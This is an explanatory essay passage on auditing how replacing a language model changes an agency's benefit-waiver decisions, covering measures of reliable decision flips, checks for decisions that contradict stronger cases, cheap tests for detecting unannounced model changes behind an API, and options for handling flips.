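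Cacioli tested models on 2,000 questions about physics, law, psychology and economics at a temperature of 0.7. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, a small Chinese model, accuracy rose from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent. This modest gain combined reliable improvements on 306 questions with reliable declines on 254. At least half of these changes were nearly complete reversals, in which the number of correct runs out of ten changed by nine or more. The newer model improved in three subjects but not in law, where it did reliably worse on about five questions for every four on which it improved.

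For a second pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, Cacioli compared the index with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs missed 42 per cent of the changes that were reliable by the index, and a quarter of the changes they showed were unreliable. These figures are approximate because the paper gives two totals for the reliable changes in this pair, 426 and 591. The models in both pairs had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the questions were so easy or so hard that neither version's answers varied.

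The index can mislead on borderline files because it uses one average error for all files, most of which hardly vary. If both versions grant a waiver on a file exactly half the time, ten runs on each will differ by two or more waivers about 50 per cent of the time. With S at 0.09, the index would classify each of those differences as reliable. Cacioli considers the single error figure cautious, because separate figures for easy and hard questions produced an even larger number of reliable changes, but also accepts that noise varies with a question's difficulty and that a more elaborate statistical model would handle this better.

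An agency can check for false positives by running the full set of replays twice on the old version and calculating the index between the two sets. If the index marks 3 per cent of files as reliably changed when nothing has changed, the agency knows how much to discount the result for the new version. The extra replays are practical because ten runs per file may be more than necessary. Cacioli estimates that three per question would give a reliability of 0.90, which for 1,000 files and two versions means 6,000 runs instead of 20,000.

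If an agent running at temperature zero always gives the same answer to the same file, repeated runs show no noise. Every decision that changes when the model is replaced then looks like a reliable difference, unless the agency raises the temperature or rewords the files to measure the noise.

### Decisions that contradict a stronger case

If the agency has a list of factors, an audit can also compare different people's files, as Mr B does. An auditor can use the result model of precedent to search the archive for refusals of people whose files were at least as favourable as the file of someone who received a waiver. The contradiction rate is the share of decisions that conflict with at least one other decision in this way.

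van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) wrote software for this check and tried it on real data in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*. ("A fortiori" reasoning means that if a weaker case succeeded, a stronger one should too.) One dataset described 5,873 people arrested in the United States, with their age, sex, earlier offences and time in custody, and recorded whether each was arrested and jailed for a new offence within two years. The software treated reoffending as the outcome to be settled by precedent. Only 8 per cent of the cases were free of contradictions.

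A few unusual cases accounted for most of the conflicts. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend, and his case conflicts with those of 1,765 people who seemed less likely to reoffend than he was but did. A 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences did reoffend, and her case conflicts with those of 2,296 people who seemed more likely to reoffend than she was but did not. Together, these two cases conflict with more than two-thirds of the dataset.

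Nobody had decided these outcomes, so there was no reason for them to follow precedent. When van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the data to age and earlier offences and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a fixed rule, the contradictions disappeared. The check can therefore distinguish a consistent rule from events that follow no rule, at least in a simple example.

In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, the same group applied the check to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Its risk scores looked highly inconsistent, which the researchers attribute to information that the program used but the dataset lacked. Its recommended supervision levels were highly consistent. The check also exposed errors in the data.

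A benefits agency would face both problems. One mistaken waiver for someone with 50,000 euros in savings would contradict the refusal of every poorer person with an otherwise similar file, and could raise the rate from almost nothing to 30 per cent. The auditor should check the cases that cause the most conflicts and recalculate the rate without those that turn out to be mistakes. If the archive leaves out a fact that officials properly considered, such as illness, two sound decisions will appear to conflict.

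The check also depends on knowing whether each factor counts for or against a given outcome. The slides *decision making in dutch administrative law* describe a master's project in which Joep Nouwens worked out these directions from data, for 15,843 Dutch administrative cases with 123 features, and had experts check them. That is a lot of work for one audit, but the agency could reuse the list of directions for every later version of the model.

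To compare two model versions, the auditor can calculate each version's rate of conflicting decisions on the same 1,000 files. The files must be the same because a larger archive has more chances for conflict. If the rate rises from 4 to 7 per cent, the new version treats similar people less consistently.

### Finding a change that nobody announced

An agency that rents a model through a company's interface may not know when to run an audit, because the company can change the model, the software or the hardware without changing the version name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16 per cent of requests to one of its models.

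*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a very cheap way to detect that a model has changed. The researchers sent a model the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the researchers averaged them over a batch of requests and compared the averages with those from a later batch. To judge the difference, they pooled the two batches, split the pool at random many times, and counted how often a random split produced a difference as large as the real one. If it almost never did, the model had probably changed.

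In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices. Monitoring 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes. None were among the 19 services that OpenAI offered directly, and two were among four on Microsoft's Azure. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, but both declined to give details.

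Only 23 per cent of the services that the group could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, reported the probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a test that needs only the text of the reply. They look for short inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at temperature zero. Such near-ties make borderline waivers unstable, but they are useful for this test because even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie and one of the two answers disappears.

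In regular use, the test sends five such inputs three times each. If nothing has changed and both answers are equally likely, the chance that one input gives the same answer three times is 1 in 4, and the chance that all five do so is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model with about twice as many parameters.

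An agency cannot tell from these alarms whether its waiver decisions have changed. The probability method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a change that breaks a tie between two words may not affect any claimant. A provider could also recognise the test requests and answer them from a stored copy, although Chauvin and colleagues think its reputation would suffer more if anyone found out. An alarm is therefore a reason to replay the reference files that day rather than at the next scheduled audit.

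### What the agency can do about flips

The simplest response is for the agency to freeze the model by continuing to use the version it has tested. This prevents flips for as long as the freeze lasts, but it also preserves the old version's mistakes, including the 30 that the June version would have corrected in the example. If the agency rents the model, the provider decides when the freeze ends. This can happen abruptly, as it did when the provider redirected requests for the Mistral model to a different one. An agency that runs an open model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, but it must pay for the hardware and the staff to maintain it, and its model will fall further behind the best available. The eventual replacement will then probably cause more flips than several small updates would have caused one at a time.

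Training for compatibility lets the agency accept most of the new version's improvements, but it requires permission to train the model, a set of files with answers the agency trusts, and retraining after each update. Echterhoff and colleagues note that several earlier methods needed both versions in memory for every decision. Their adapter avoids this, but it left at least 60 per cent of the negative flips in place. For discretionary decisions, the agency would first have to choose which past outcomes to train on. If it used all the March decisions, it would train the new version to repeat the mistakes in them.

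The agency could also send risky files back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this in three examples, returning the riskiest 10 per cent of answers each time. It produced a clear net gain in only one, a programming test of 164 tasks, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or about three tasks. With the better warning sign for each example, the method caught roughly 30 to 40 per cent of negative flips. But it also returned some answers that the new model had got right and the old one had got wrong, which cancelled out much of the benefit.

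When there are only two possible outcomes, an agency that still has both versions can find the flips without a warning sign, by running each new file on both and sending a caseworker the ones on which they disagree. In the example, the caseworker would review 90 files in every 1,000, and the agency would need twice the computing. The caseworker would see Mr B's file with one waiver and one refusal, and could look up cases like Ms A's before deciding. This seems the best use of an old version in its last months, but it becomes impossible once the provider retires that version. After that, the agency can only send caseworkers the files that resemble past flips, which is much less precise.

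Accepting the change with notice takes the least computing but is the worst option for claimants who would have done better under the old version. It is defensible when the audit has found a pattern, such as a stricter view of high rents, and an official has adopted that pattern for good reasons. The agency can then honour the old practice until an announced date. If the old version may become unavailable before that date, the agency has to write the old practice into the new version's instructions and replay the files again to check that it follows them. Notice doesn't help when the changed decisions follow no pattern, because the agency could tell people only that some of them would get a different answer for no reason it could identify.

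### Which outcome was right?

An audit can provide good evidence about what caused a refusal. If Mr B complains, the agency can run his file many times on both versions. On the figures used earlier, the March version would grant him a waiver 60 per cent of the time and the June version 45 per cent. With ten runs on each version, the agency could easily miss that gap. With about 170 on each, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the runs should still cost little. The result could support his belief that the update reduced his chances.

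The same runs cannot show whether Mr B ought to have a waiver. Calculating the negative flip rate requires a known right answer, which came from an answer key or a program's test results in the research on flips. The agency has reviewers instead, who may disagree about what counts as hardship, just as caseworkers do. If three of them read his file and two favour a waiver, the agency has learned only its reviewers' opinions. The law still allows both outcomes, so somebody with authority over the policy has to choose.
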